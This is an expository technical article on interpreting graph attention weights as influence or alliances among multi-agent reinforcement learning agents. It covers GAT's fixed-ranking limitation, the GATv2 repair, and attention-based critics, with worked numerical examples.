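# Graph attention networks for modelling influence and coalitions among learning agents

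## Learning agents, interaction graphs and kinds of dependence

Multi-agent reinforcement learning uses rewards to train several agents in an environment where each agent's outcome can depend on what the others do. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, players in a video game or traders in a simulated market. A graph attention network is a neural network that operates on a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, and learns how much weight each node gives to each of its neighbours. When the nodes are agents, researchers often interpret these weights as showing who influences whom and who is allied with whom.

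Reading attention weights as influence is easy to get wrong, because "influence" has several meanings in this field and none of them is defined as a weight inside a network. The reading is attractive because the trained system already computes the weights.

### A game played over time

The usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes such a game as having a set of agents and a set of environment states, with each agent having its own actions, observations and reward function. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, normally a partial view of the state, and chooses an action. The state then changes with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the agents' actions, and each agent receives a reward.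 Each agent aims for a high expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Predator-Prey, a standard test environment, is a small example with all these parts. Several predators search a square grid for a stationary prey, and at each step a predator moves one cell or stays where it is. Each predator sees only the cells near it. A predator that reaches the prey stops there and collects reward until the episode ends, and the reward is higher when more predators arrive. What one predator has seen is therefore useful to the others.

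When each agent has its own reward, there is in general no single best way for the whole group to play. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, take the viewpoint of one agent instead. If the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, that agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the solution is its best response. When every agent plays a best response to the others, the group is in a Nash equilibrium.

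During training, the agents all learn at once, so the environment each one faces keeps changing even when its own behaviour does not. Any measurement of which agents depend on which others therefore reflects how they behaved at the time, and it can go out of date as training continues.

### Policy and critic

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent has observed so far and outputs a probability for each available action. Many training methods add a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Its estimate may depend on the state alone or on the state and the actions of all the agents. Training then uses these estimates to adjust the policy's action probabilities.

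The two networks can take different inputs. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts multi-agent methods into three types by what information they allow and when. Some centralise both training and action, so each agent's choice can depend on information from all the agents. Others let each agent learn and act alone. Centralised training for decentralised execution lies between these. Training may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but the finished agents act on local information only. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for cooperative agents. Amato writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it, and that it fits cooperative problems most naturally but can also be used for competitive and mixed ones.

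In Predator-Prey, a critic trained this way could receive the whole grid as input, including the prey and every predator, while each predator's policy receives only a few cells. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is legitimate because the agents do not need the critic once they act. Engineers usually discard the critic after training. Some systems also let agents send one another messages while they act, which gives each policy more information. An attention layer can be part of the critic or the policy, but weights in a discarded critic cannot directly affect the finished agents' actions.

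### The interaction graph and message passing

In an interaction graph, the nodes are agents and the links show which agents may affect or inform which others. In *PRIMAL3* (2026), a paper on finding paths for many agents at once, a link between two agents means that one is relevant to the other at that moment, and the links can change from step to step. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues give links a stronger meaning, the influence of the source agent over the target.

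That convention for drawing the graph doesn't involve any measurement. Of the twelve methods in their survey, six start by letting every agent's information reach a central node that serves them all, and the other six restrict exchange to agents that are near one another. Several then learn to remove or reweight some links. Initially, then, a link usually means that information could flow along it, for example because the agents are within radio range.

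Message passing moves information along the links. Each agent starts with a list of numbers, called its features, that encodes its observation. It receives its neighbours' features as messages, combines them with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or an average, and uses the result to update its own features. One round of this is one layer of the network.

Two layers carry information across two links. Suppose agent A receives information from B, and B from C, but there is no link from C to A. After the first layer, B's features contain some information about C's observation, and after the second, A's features do too. A's network can therefore depend on C's observation even without a direct link. If the agents are physically separate, the second layer requires a second exchange of messages. In Predator-Prey, this relaying means that information about the prey can travel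 beyond the range of any one predator's transmitter.

A graph attention layer differs from simpler graph networks in how it combines messages. Simpler networks fix each neighbour's weight in advance, either equally or by a formula based on the number of links. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes graph attention networks as adaptively assigning importance to neighbours. Each receiving agent gives each sender an attention weight between 0 and 1, computed from the agents' features, and the receiver's weights sum to 1.

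### Coalitions and coalition structures

A link joins two agents, but a coalition, a set of agents that act together for shared benefit, can be larger. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader mathematical definition, in which any non-empty subset of the agents counts, whether or not its members act together. According to *Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues), coalitions in practice are typically short-lived, forming for a purpose and dissolving when that purpose no longer applies. Their members typically coordinate with one another but not with outsiders, and usually have no hierarchy.

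A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions, with every agent in exactly one. (Some researchers allow overlapping membership, but the standard definition does not.) Take four agents, A, B, C and D, with A allied to B and C allied to D. The coalition structure is {A,B}, {C,D}. It is one of fifteen that four agents can form:

| Sizes of the coalitions | Number of structures | Example |
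|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | {A,B,C,D} |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | {A,B,C}, {D} |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | {A,B}, {C,D} |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 6 | {A,B}, {C}, {D} |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |

Four agents have twelve possible one-way links between them. Since each link may be present or absent, there are 4,096 possible interaction graphs, even without weights. A graph contains much more information than a coalition structure, so inferring alliances from a graph requires a rule for converting one into the other. The choice of rule is a substantive assumption, because two agents may exchange a lot of information either as partners or as rivals monitoring each other.

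### Where alliances can form

The rewards determine whether there are any alliances to discover. If all agents receive the same reward, they are one team by construction. If two fixed teams compete, as in simulated soccer, the designer has also chosen the sides, and a network that separates them has recovered something already in the rules. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, make the related point that members of fixed teams must coordinate but never have to form a team.

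In mixed-motive games, agents' rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed, so each agent has reasons both to cooperate and to compete (*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, 2025). Alliances can form and break in these games. They can also do so in some games that look purely competitive, because with three or more players, two can gain together at the expense of a third even when the total payoff is constant.

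Hughes and colleagues built a game called Gifting to study this. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of those chips to another player or discard it. When no player has chips of its own colour left, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the lead split it. In a three-player game, each player gets one third if everyone discards. Two players who swap chips get one half each, but either of them can do better by accepting gifts and giving none back.

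Three agents that learned independently soon stopped giving and settled for the three-way draw. When the experimenters replaced one of them with a program that copied whatever a particular learner did, that learner took up giving and reached the two-way draw. Two agents that could sign binding contracts with each other also reached it consistently against a third that could not. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can adapt to existing reciprocity but cannot create it. Gifting does not seem to be unusual. In 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, 54% contained a situation in which one player's fixed behaviour left the other two with a social dilemma, where distrust or greed stands in the way of a better joint result.

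The rules of Gifting extend to four players, so we can calculate payoffs for the coalitions {A,B} and {C,D}. If both pairs swap all their chips, everyone ends with five and each player gets a quarter of the prize. If A instead discards one chip that should have gone to B, B ends with four chips and drops out of the tie, and A, C and D get a third each. A gains from betraying its ally, and so do its rivals. Likewise, if C cheats D, A's payoff rises from a quarter to a third although A has done nothing differently. A's payoff therefore depends on C's conduct as well as B's, even though C is not its ally.

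Mixed-motive games are under-represented in the research. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a set of mixed-motive environments, observes that the field's benchmarks have historically been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) made a similar point based on citation counts. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider cooperative scenarios the most relevant setting for learned communication. Researchers have thus developed graph methods largely on tasks where alliances are fixed, so these tasks are a weak test of whether a network can find alliances.

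### Three kinds of dependence

When someone writes that agent C influences agent A, the claim may concern a network, a pattern of behaviour or a game.

A network uses information from C if its output changes when that information changes or disappears. For example, A's policy uses information from C if blanking out C's messages shifts the probabilities that the policy gives to A's actions. The network may also be a critic, whose output is an estimate of reward.

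Behavioural influence is how much one agent's action changes what another agent does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it counterfactually. They compare the second agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent did, with those probabilities averaged over what the first agent might have done. In one of their games, an agent moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view, and the neighbour changed its plans. Agents that earned extra reward for such influence collected more reward as a group. But the researchers warn that an agent may also influence another in a non-cooperative way, so strong influence does not prove that two agents are allied.

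Strategic dependence is how much one agent's payoff, or its best action, changes with what another agent does. In gifting, for example, a player does best to discard against players who always discard, but to give against a copier. Koller and Milch precisely define dependence for the best action. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates their definition, one decision relies on another if changing only the rule for the other decision can make an optimal rule for the first no longer optimal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw these dependencies as a "relevance graph" with decisions as nodes. It looks like an interaction graph with attention weights, but it is derived from an analysis of the game, not from a trained network.

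An agent's payoff can depend on another agent's action even when its best action does not. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoff depends heavily on what the other does, but defecting is always the best choice. A statement about strategic dependence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the dependence is in payoff or in best action.

The three quantities need not agree. A critic may use C's position to predict A's reward even though A's policy never receives any information about C, so C need not influence A's behaviour. B may have learned to copy a move of A's that does not affect anyone's reward, in which case A has behavioural influence on B without strategic dependence. A's payoff may also depend on trades between C and D that A cannot see and therefore cannot react to.

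"Influence" has other meanings in the literature. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) measures the effect of one agent on what happens to another. An agent that blocks a doorway therefore influences any agent that wants to go through, even if the second agent keeps choosing the same action. Oliehoek and colleagues use "influence" for what an agent needs to know about the rest of the system to respond as well as possible. Their example is a waiter, who may need to know how long the cook will take but not how the cook prepares the food. Under this definition, a good network could safely ignore most of what another agent observes and does, even if a great deal depends on that agent.

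Suppose a network has learned the four-player game and A's attention weight on B is 0.7. To conclude from this that B influences A and that the two are allied, we must assume that the weight shows what the network uses, and that what the network uses matches who depends on whom in the game. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

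## How a graph attention layer assigns weights between agents

An attention weight such as A's 0.7 on B comes from a short calculation on the features of A, B and A's other neighbours. The form of that calculation rules out some interpretations of the weight, regardless of the game or the length of training.

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the layer and tested it on citation networks and protein data. They thought analysing the weights might make the network easier to interpret, but wrote that interpreting them properly would require knowledge of the dataset, and left this to future work. Multi-agent learning researchers have often gone further. For example, Yang, Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention*, use a graph attention module to help describe how other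 agents' actions influence an agent.

### One layer, step by step

Let i be the receiving agent and j a sender, with feature vectors hᵢ and hⱼ. The layer first multiplies every agent's vector by the same learned matrix W, which gives Whᵢ and Whⱼ.

It then computes a score for each link. It joins the two vectors into one list, takes the dot product with a learned vector a (multiplying matching entries and adding up the results), and applies a function called LeakyReLU:

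eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ, Whⱼ])

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, 0.2 in the original design. The layer computes scores only for links in the interaction graph. Veličković and colleagues counted each node among its own neighbours, so an agent also has a score for its own features.

The softmax function turns a receiver's scores into weights:

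αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The sum runs over all of i's neighbours k. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Finally, the layer adds up the senders' vectors in these proportions and applies another nonlinear function, σ, to get the receiver's new features:

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ)

The layer uses the same W and a for every pair of agents, so it stores nothing specific to A and B and recomputes the weight between them from their features at every time step. If two senders have identical features, a receiver gives them equal weights.

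Consider the four agents with alliances {A,B} and {C,D}. Each agent has a single feature x, which is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Let W be 1 and a be (2, 1), so that the score is LeakyReLU(2xᵢ + xⱼ), and suppose for now that A and C each receive from B and D only. A's scores are 3 for B and 1 for D, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. C's scores are −0.2 for B and −0.6 for D, which give weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Both A and C therefore give more weight to B, even though B is C's rival.

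### Heads, layers, queries and keys

A layer usually contains several copies of this calculation, called heads, each with its own W and a. The layer joins the heads' outputs into one longer vector, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made learning more stable, and used eight in the first layer of their citation models. With eight heads, A has eight weights on B. In their drawing of the network, the thickness of each line is the sum of all eight heads' weights in both directions, so it doesn't show whether A attends to B more than B does to A.

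Layers can also be stacked. The second layer's weight on B then applies to features that already contain information from B's neighbours, so the weights alone are not enough to trace one agent's effect. Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications*, stack up to as many layers as there are agents, which lets information cross any connected network. In one StarCraft battle with six agents and a short communication range, the win rate was 77% with one layer and 84% with three, and adding three more made almost no difference. They also replaced attention with a plain average of the neighbours. Attention did better at every depth in one battle, but in two others the plain average matched it once there were enough layers, so the differences between the learned weights cannot have been essential to winning those two.

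Some systems compute the score differently, using the method of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *SACHI*, apply it to cooperating agents. One learned matrix, Q, turns the receiver's features into a "query", and another, K, turns the sender's into a "key". The score is their dot product, scaled by the number of entries d:

eᵢⱼ = (Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ) / √d

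As before, softmax turns the scores into weights. If Q and K are both 1 in the example, the score is xᵢxⱼ, which is +1 for two agents on the same side and −1 for two on opposite sides. A then gives a weight of 0.88 to B, and C gives 0.88 to D, so one head is enough to show both alliances.

### The fixed ranking in the original design

With the original score, no single head can do this. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved it by splitting a into two halves, a₁ for the receiver and a₂ for the sender:

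eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁·Whᵢ + a₂·Whⱼ)

The first term, rᵢ, is the same for all of agent i's senders, and the second, sⱼ, does not depend on i. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so agent i ranks its senders by sⱼ, and all receivers rank the senders they share in the same order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention. In dynamic attention, each receiver can rank a different sender first.

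Now suppose all four agents can receive from one another, and each agent's largest weight should go to its ally. A must give B more weight than D, which requires s_B > s_D, while C must give D more weight than B, which requires s_D > s_B. No choice of features, W or a can satisfy both, so more training cannot help.

One head can get at most one alliance right. If the common order is A, B, C, D, then A and B correctly rank each other first among the other agents, but C and D also rank A first. Someone reading these weights might conclude that A leads all four agents, even though the formula forces this pattern.

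The order is the same for all receivers at a given moment, but it can change over time because the values of sⱼ change with the agents' features.

Brody and colleagues built a task called DictionaryLookup to demonstrate this limitation. Half the nodes in a graph each hold a letter and a number. The other half hold only a letter, and each must output the number stored with its letter, so each must attend to a different node. The original layer with one head failed even on its training data, at every size they tried. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. A repaired version with a single head was fully accurate on both, even with 100 letters.

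In a graph attention network, the receiver's features can change the weights but not the ranking of the senders. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the flaw when they write that the weight depends only on the sender's features. In the worked example, A and C both ranked B above D, but A gave B 0.88 and C gave it 0.60, because C's scores fell on the flatter part of LeakyReLU, which moved them closer together. Brody and colleagues describe this as the receiver changing only the "sharpness" of the distribution. But if all the sums rᵢ + sⱼ are positive, LeakyReLU leaves them unchanged, the softmax cancels rᵢ, and receivers with the same senders give them identical weights.

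Brody and colleagues advise that the original layer, with its fixed ranking, is sufficient if the problem has one global ranking of influential nodes, and they report that Veličković agreed the datasets of 2017 may have been like that. It would also suit a team with a single scout whose observations matter most to everyone. It does not suit alliances, because the most important partner differs from agent to agent. *MA-VLCM* (Shaik, Parameshwaran and colleagues, 2026) still gives the original formula for the graph attention module of a critic that evaluates teams of robots, so anyone interpreting a system's weights as alliances first needs to check which formula it uses.

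### The GATv2 repair

The repaired layer, GATv2, has the same ingredients in a different order:

eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ, hⱼ])

W now multiplies the joined list, so each entry of the result can mix the receiver's features with the sender's. The nonlinear LeakyReLU then acts on these mixtures before the dot product with a, so the score no longer depends on a simple sum of a receiver's term and a sender's term. Brody and colleagues proved that, with suitable parameters, this layer can make each receiver give any chosen sender the highest score.

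In the four-agent example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let a be (1, 1). The score becomes

LeakyReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ) + LeakyReLU(−xᵢ − xⱼ)

The score is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 for two agents on the same side and 0 for two on opposite sides. If every agent receives from the other three, each gives its ally the largest weight. A's weights are 0.71 on B and 0.14 each on C and D, and C's weight on D is also 0.71.

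This example shows only that GATv2 can represent the alliances. The layer received each agent's side as a feature, whereas in a real game the network would have to infer it from what the agents observe.

Both changes of order are necessary. *A Bird's-Eye Tutorial of Graph Attention Architectures* (2022) describes the fix correctly in words but prints the score as a · LeakyReLU([Whᵢ, Whⱼ]), with W still applied to each agent separately. Because LeakyReLU works entry by entry, this score is the sum of one term for the receiver and one for the sender, and the softmax cancels the receiver's term. A layer built from the printed formula would therefore have weights that don't depend on the receiver at all, which makes it worse than the original.

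To keep the number of parameters equal in their experiments, Brody and colleagues used the same matrix for the receiver's and sender's halves of W. The score then depends only on the sum hᵢ + hⱼ, so A's score for B always equals B's score for A, even when influence is one-sided. The worked example has this property too. The two weights can still differ, because softmax normalises A's score for B over A's neighbours and B's score for A over B's neighbours.

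The query-key score also avoids the fixed ranking, but Brody and colleagues point out a limit. If three senders' features lie on a straight line, the score changes at a constant rate along it, so no receiver can rank the middle sender strictly first. They expect this to do little harm in practice, since each node has few neighbours and some nodes may never need to rank first.

### What more heads or fewer links can change

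The fixed-ranking proof applies to each head separately, and different heads can have different rankings. Suppose the original layer has two heads in the example where A and C receive from B and D. The first head uses LeakyReLU(2xᵢ + xⱼ), as before, and the second uses LeakyReLU(−2xᵢ − xⱼ).

| | A's weight on B | A's weight on D | C's weight on B | C's weight on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
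| Head 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Head 1 gives B the largest weight for both receivers, and head 2 gives D the largest weight for both, so an analyst who looked at either head alone would get one of the two alliances wrong. The average of the two heads' weights shows both alliances, because each receiver's weights are sharper in the head that favours its ally. Extra heads can therefore overcome the limit, but the network itself never uses this average. Each head applies its weights to vectors made with its own W, and the layer normally concatenates the results instead of averaging them.

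Removing links can also help, because the contradiction arises only when two receivers share two senders and need to rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the agents stand in a line, A–B–C–D, and each receives only from its neighbours. B must rank A above C, and C must rank D above B. The common order A, D, B, C satisfies both. However, much of the weighting now comes from the graph. A's only neighbour is B, so A gives B a weight of 1 whether they are allies or enemies. The same caution applies when the network chooses the links itself through hard attention, a learned yes-or-no choice about each link.

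### Weight and contribution

Each sender adds the weight αᵢⱼ times the vector Whⱼ to the receiver's new features, so its contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. Shaik, Wang and Smereka describe the weights as encoding each neighbour's relative contribution, which holds only if the vectors are about equally long. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector rather than the weight alone.

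Suppose A receives from the other three agents as follows:

| Sender | Weight | Length of vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

B gets most of the attention and contributes least. C and D contribute equally, although C's weight is three times D's.

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates passages of text. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model, the marker's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words there was almost no such correlation. Whether some agents in a multi-agent network also receive large weights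 but contribute little has to be measured in each system.

Length is a better guide than weight alone, but it leaves out direction. If the contributions of C and D in the table point in opposite directions, they cancel exactly, and only B's 0.06 remains. Later parts of the network may also respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Finding out whether A's action depends on B requires changing B's input and checking whether A's action changes.

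### Shares of a fixed total

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between a receiver's scores. The ratio of receiver i's weights on senders j and k is exp(eᵢⱼ − eᵢₖ), so adding 10 to all of i's scores would leave its weights the same. The weights always sum to 1, even when the receiver needs nobody's information.

In language models, surplus attention tends to concentrate on particular tokens (the units of text the model processes), according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that this is sometimes unavoidable. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding inputs when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. To do this accurately, a one-layer softmax model must put nearly all its weight on the uninformative first token whenever there is no trigger.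 A model whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the task without doing so.

Ran-Milo's theorem concerns sequences of tokens, but each agent's attention weights must also sum to one. If many agents give a large weight to one teammate, that teammate may be their leader, or they may be assigning it unneeded weight because its features make this harmless.

Substantial weights on other agents may mean only that the network never learned to ignore them. An agent that needs no information from its neighbours could give its link to itself a weight of 1, and Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, tested whether GATv2 learns to do this. They gave each node features that directly encoded the answer it had to produce, and assigned the answers at random, so its neighbours' features could only mislead it. GATv2 reached 99.8% accuracy with one layer, but 53% with two and 32% with five, because it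 kept mixing in the neighbours' features. Ignoring them requires large values in a, which the researchers argue are hard to reach because of the dynamics of training. Their modified layer, which learns separate versions of a for a node itself and for its neighbours, stayed at about 99.9%.

Comparing weights across receivers is also risky. In the GATv2 example, A gave B a weight of 0.71. Adding a link from A to itself, which also scores 1.6, lowers B's weight to 0.42 although nothing about A or B has changed. An agent with one neighbour must give it a weight of 1, while an agent with ten equally scored neighbours gives each of them 0.1. Summing the weights each sender receives to find the most influential agent therefore favours senders whose receivers have few other neighbours. Dividing each weight by the equal share, 1 over the number of neighbours, corrects for this but still does not show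 whether the receiver needed any of its neighbours.

### No sign for friend or enemy

Every softmax weight is positive, so the weight alone doesn't show whether an agent is an ally or an enemy. In the four-player version of Gifting, A loses if its ally B withholds a chip, but gains if C cheats D. A network that predicts A's reward could give large weights to both B and C because both affect that reward, even though these two actions move it in opposite directions.

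The vector Whⱼ can still contain information about whether a sender's behaviour is good or bad for the receiver, and later layers can use it. Some graph networks, such as FAGCN, which Mustafa and Burkholz discuss, also allow negative coefficients. But a negative coefficient only means that the layer subtracts the sender's features, which does not necessarily indicate hostility. For example, an agent might subtract an ally's position from its own to work out how far apart they are.

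## Attention inside the critic and inside the policy

An attention layer works the same way in a critic and in a policy, but the two networks use its output differently. In a critic, agent A's weight on agent B controls how much of B's observation and action goes into a prediction of A's reward, even if A's policy never receives anything from B. In a policy, the weight controls how much of B's message goes into A's choice of action. To interpret a reported weight of 0.7, readers need to know which network it comes from.

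### How Actor-Attention-Critic predicts reward

Iqbal and Sha (2019) developed an early attention critic in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observation, while its critic can use every agent's observation and action.

The critic first encodes each agent j's observation and action as a vector eⱼ. It computes query-key scores between agent i and each of the others, and softmax turns them into weights. It then adds up the other agents' transformed vectors vⱼ in these proportions:

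xᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

The sum leaves out agent i itself, whose encoding takes a separate path. A small network fᵢ combines the two into an estimate of i's future reward:

Qᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, xᵢ)

Each of the four heads computes its own version of xᵢ, and the critic joins them into one vector. Training reduces the squared difference between Qᵢ and a target, rᵢ + γQᵢ′, where rᵢ is the reward i has just received and Qᵢ′ is the estimate for the next step. (The full target also includes a bonus for varied behaviour.) The weight on B therefore tends to grow when B's data make the prediction more accurate, whether B is a partner, a rival or an uninvolved agent with useful observations.

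Because eᵢ has its own path, the output of fᵢ may not depend on xᵢ at all, and the weights will still sum to 1. A weight of 0.7 on B is B's share of the other agents' combined input to the critic, and that input may have almost no effect on the critic's output.

The critic affects the policy only through training. The method judges an action of agent i by its advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of all i's possible actions, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each. The other agents' actions stay fixed in this comparison. Anything that changes i's reward by the same amount whatever i does cancels out in the subtraction, so that part of the critic's estimate doesn't affect the policy.

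Suppose that A and B can each pay 1 to give the other 3, and that a third agent, C, affects nobody. A's critic needs B's action to predict A's reward, so training should make it attend to B and not to C. If A gives half the time, the values are:

| B's action | Value if A gives | Value if A keeps | Average | Advantage of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Keeps | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

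Training pushes A towards keeping by the same amount in both rows. The critic's large weight on B correctly reflects that A's payoff depends on B, but B's action does not affect what A learns to do.

Attention weights have a further limit when agents choose from a fixed list of actions, as in all of Iqbal and Sha's experiments. To get the values of all of agent A's actions in one pass, Iqbal and Sha leave A's own action out of its encoding. The weights are then the same for every action A could take, so they can't show that agent B matters to one of A's options but not to another.

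### Rovers, towers and entropy plots

Iqbal and Sha built a game called Rover-Tower in which the most useful agent to attend to is known. Four rovers must each reach a destination but cannot see their surroundings, while four towers can locate the rovers and their destinations. In each episode, the game pairs every rover with a random tower, which can send it one of five signals. The pair receives a larger penalty the farther the rover is from its destination.

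The researchers plotted one rover's attention weights under several pairings. The largest weight was always on the tower the rover was paired with, and the weights on other rovers were always near zero, although no training signal specified which tower the critic should attend to. The plots are selected and show only one rover, but they are more informative than most such plots because the weights can be checked against the known pairing.

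The critic's attention weights are evidence about which information helps it predict returns. The tower's observation shows how far the rover is from its destination, so the critic would benefit from attending to the tower even if the rover's policy ignored every signal it received.

The researchers also plotted the entropy of each head's weights during training. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention:

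H = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

With seven other agents, the entropy of an agent's attention weights ranges from 0, when one agent gets all the weight, to log 7, or about 1.95, when all seven get equal weights. In Rover-Tower, each rover appeared to use a different combination of the four heads. In Cooperative Treasure Collection, where six hunters gather treasure and deliver it to two banks, the agents used the heads in similar ways. Iqbal and Sha attribute the difference to the rewards, which are separate for each pair in Rover-Tower and largely shared in Treasure Collection.

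That explanation is plausible, but the two games also differ in what agents can see and what roles they have. Entropy doesn't measure which agent receives the attention, so a head that puts all its weight on one tower has an entropy of 0 whether that tower is the right one or the wrong one.

Iqbal and Sha's strongest evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the effect. They trained a version whose critic always gave every other agent the same weight. It did poorly in Rover-Tower, so focusing on particular agents mattered there. It was competitive with the full method in Treasure Collection, and in a third game, Cooperative Navigation, it scored −1.76 while the full method scored −1.74. A plot of the learned weights in either of the last two games would show preferences that made little difference to the result. Iqbal and Sha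 suggest that each agent's own observation was enough for a decent prediction.

In Treasure Collection, the full method's advantage over a critic that joins all agents' data into one long input grew from 17% with four agents to 208% with twelve. Iqbal and Sha credit selective attention. But a version with equal attention weights did about as well with eight agents, so much of the gain may come simply from compressing the other agents' data into a vector of fixed size.

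### Later critics

Researchers still use attention critics. *A-MADiff* (2026), a method for scheduling tasks in mobile networks, uses one to estimate the value of each action available to a given scheduler. The rationale is that some schedulers matter more than others to the current decision. *MDGAM-Based Cooperative Task Scheduling for Communication-Constrained Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses graph attention in a critic that estimates the value of the whole system's state. A large attention weight in such a critic may help predict how well the team will do without showing that one agent matters to another.

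*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) more simply gives each agent's critic data from only the K nearest agents. This keeps the input small, but in Rover-Tower it would leave out a rover's own tower whenever at least K other agents were closer.

Some systems use attention in both the critic and the policy. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025), the critic also receives the original encoding by a path that bypasses the attention layers, as in Actor-Attention-Critic. The designers gave the policy no such path, so that everything it acts on must pass through attention and the agents have to rely on collaboration. The policy therefore needs its attention output in a way the critic does not, although this does not show which teammate's contribution matters.

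### Estimating the global state from messages

The method that Shaik and colleagues published in January 2026 for teams with constrained communication has no central critic. Each agent uses messages to build its own estimate of the global state, in four steps:

1. The agent exchanges features with the agents in range.
2. A GATv2 layer weights the features and adds them up.
3. The agents repeat the exchange, so that information travels farther.
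4. Each agent joins the result to its own observation and feeds both into its policy and its value network, which plays the critic's role.

The attention weights in this system directly affect the agents' actions. But the value network uses the same attention layers, and training adjusts them to improve both the policy and the value estimates. Agent A may therefore give agent B a large weight because B's features help predict the team's reward, even if they hardly change what A does.

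Training also penalises neighbouring agents for having different estimates. The more similar their features are, the less the attention weights affect what an agent receives. If B and C both send the vector (2, 5), A receives (2, 5) however it divides its attention between them.

In StarCraft, the method won 98.9% of games in a difficult ten-agent battle, while the best of three methods with centralised training won 91.2%. It also led in a six-agent battle, 95.0% to 93.8%, but trailed in a 25-agent battle, 95.3% to 100%. Shaik and colleagues took the competing methods' results from earlier papers. Their own agents also exchange messages while acting, which centrally trained agents typically do not, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

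According to Shaik and colleagues, the attention layers let agents prioritise collaborators who strongly influence their outcomes. Their experiments measure win rates and returns, not that influence. The closest test is their comparison of attention with plain averaging, where attention did consistently better only when agents exchanged a single round of messages. Learned weights seem most useful when communication is scarce, but this does not show that the largest weights go to the most influential agents.

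### SACHI and content-dependent messages

Gupta and colleagues introduced SACHI in May 2026. Like the constrained-communication method, it combines information from teammates before each agent chooses an action. SACHI starts with a link between every pair of agents and learns only the weights of those links, while systems such as G2ANet and MAGIC also learn which links to keep.

SACHI encodes each agent's observation, passes the encodings through two query-key attention layers, adds the original encoding back in and estimates a value for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Gupta and colleagues write that the agents need no explicit communication protocol when they act, because they exchange information inside a shared model. But each agent's action values depend on other agents' encoded observations, so if the agents were separate robots, they would need a way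 to send each other that information.

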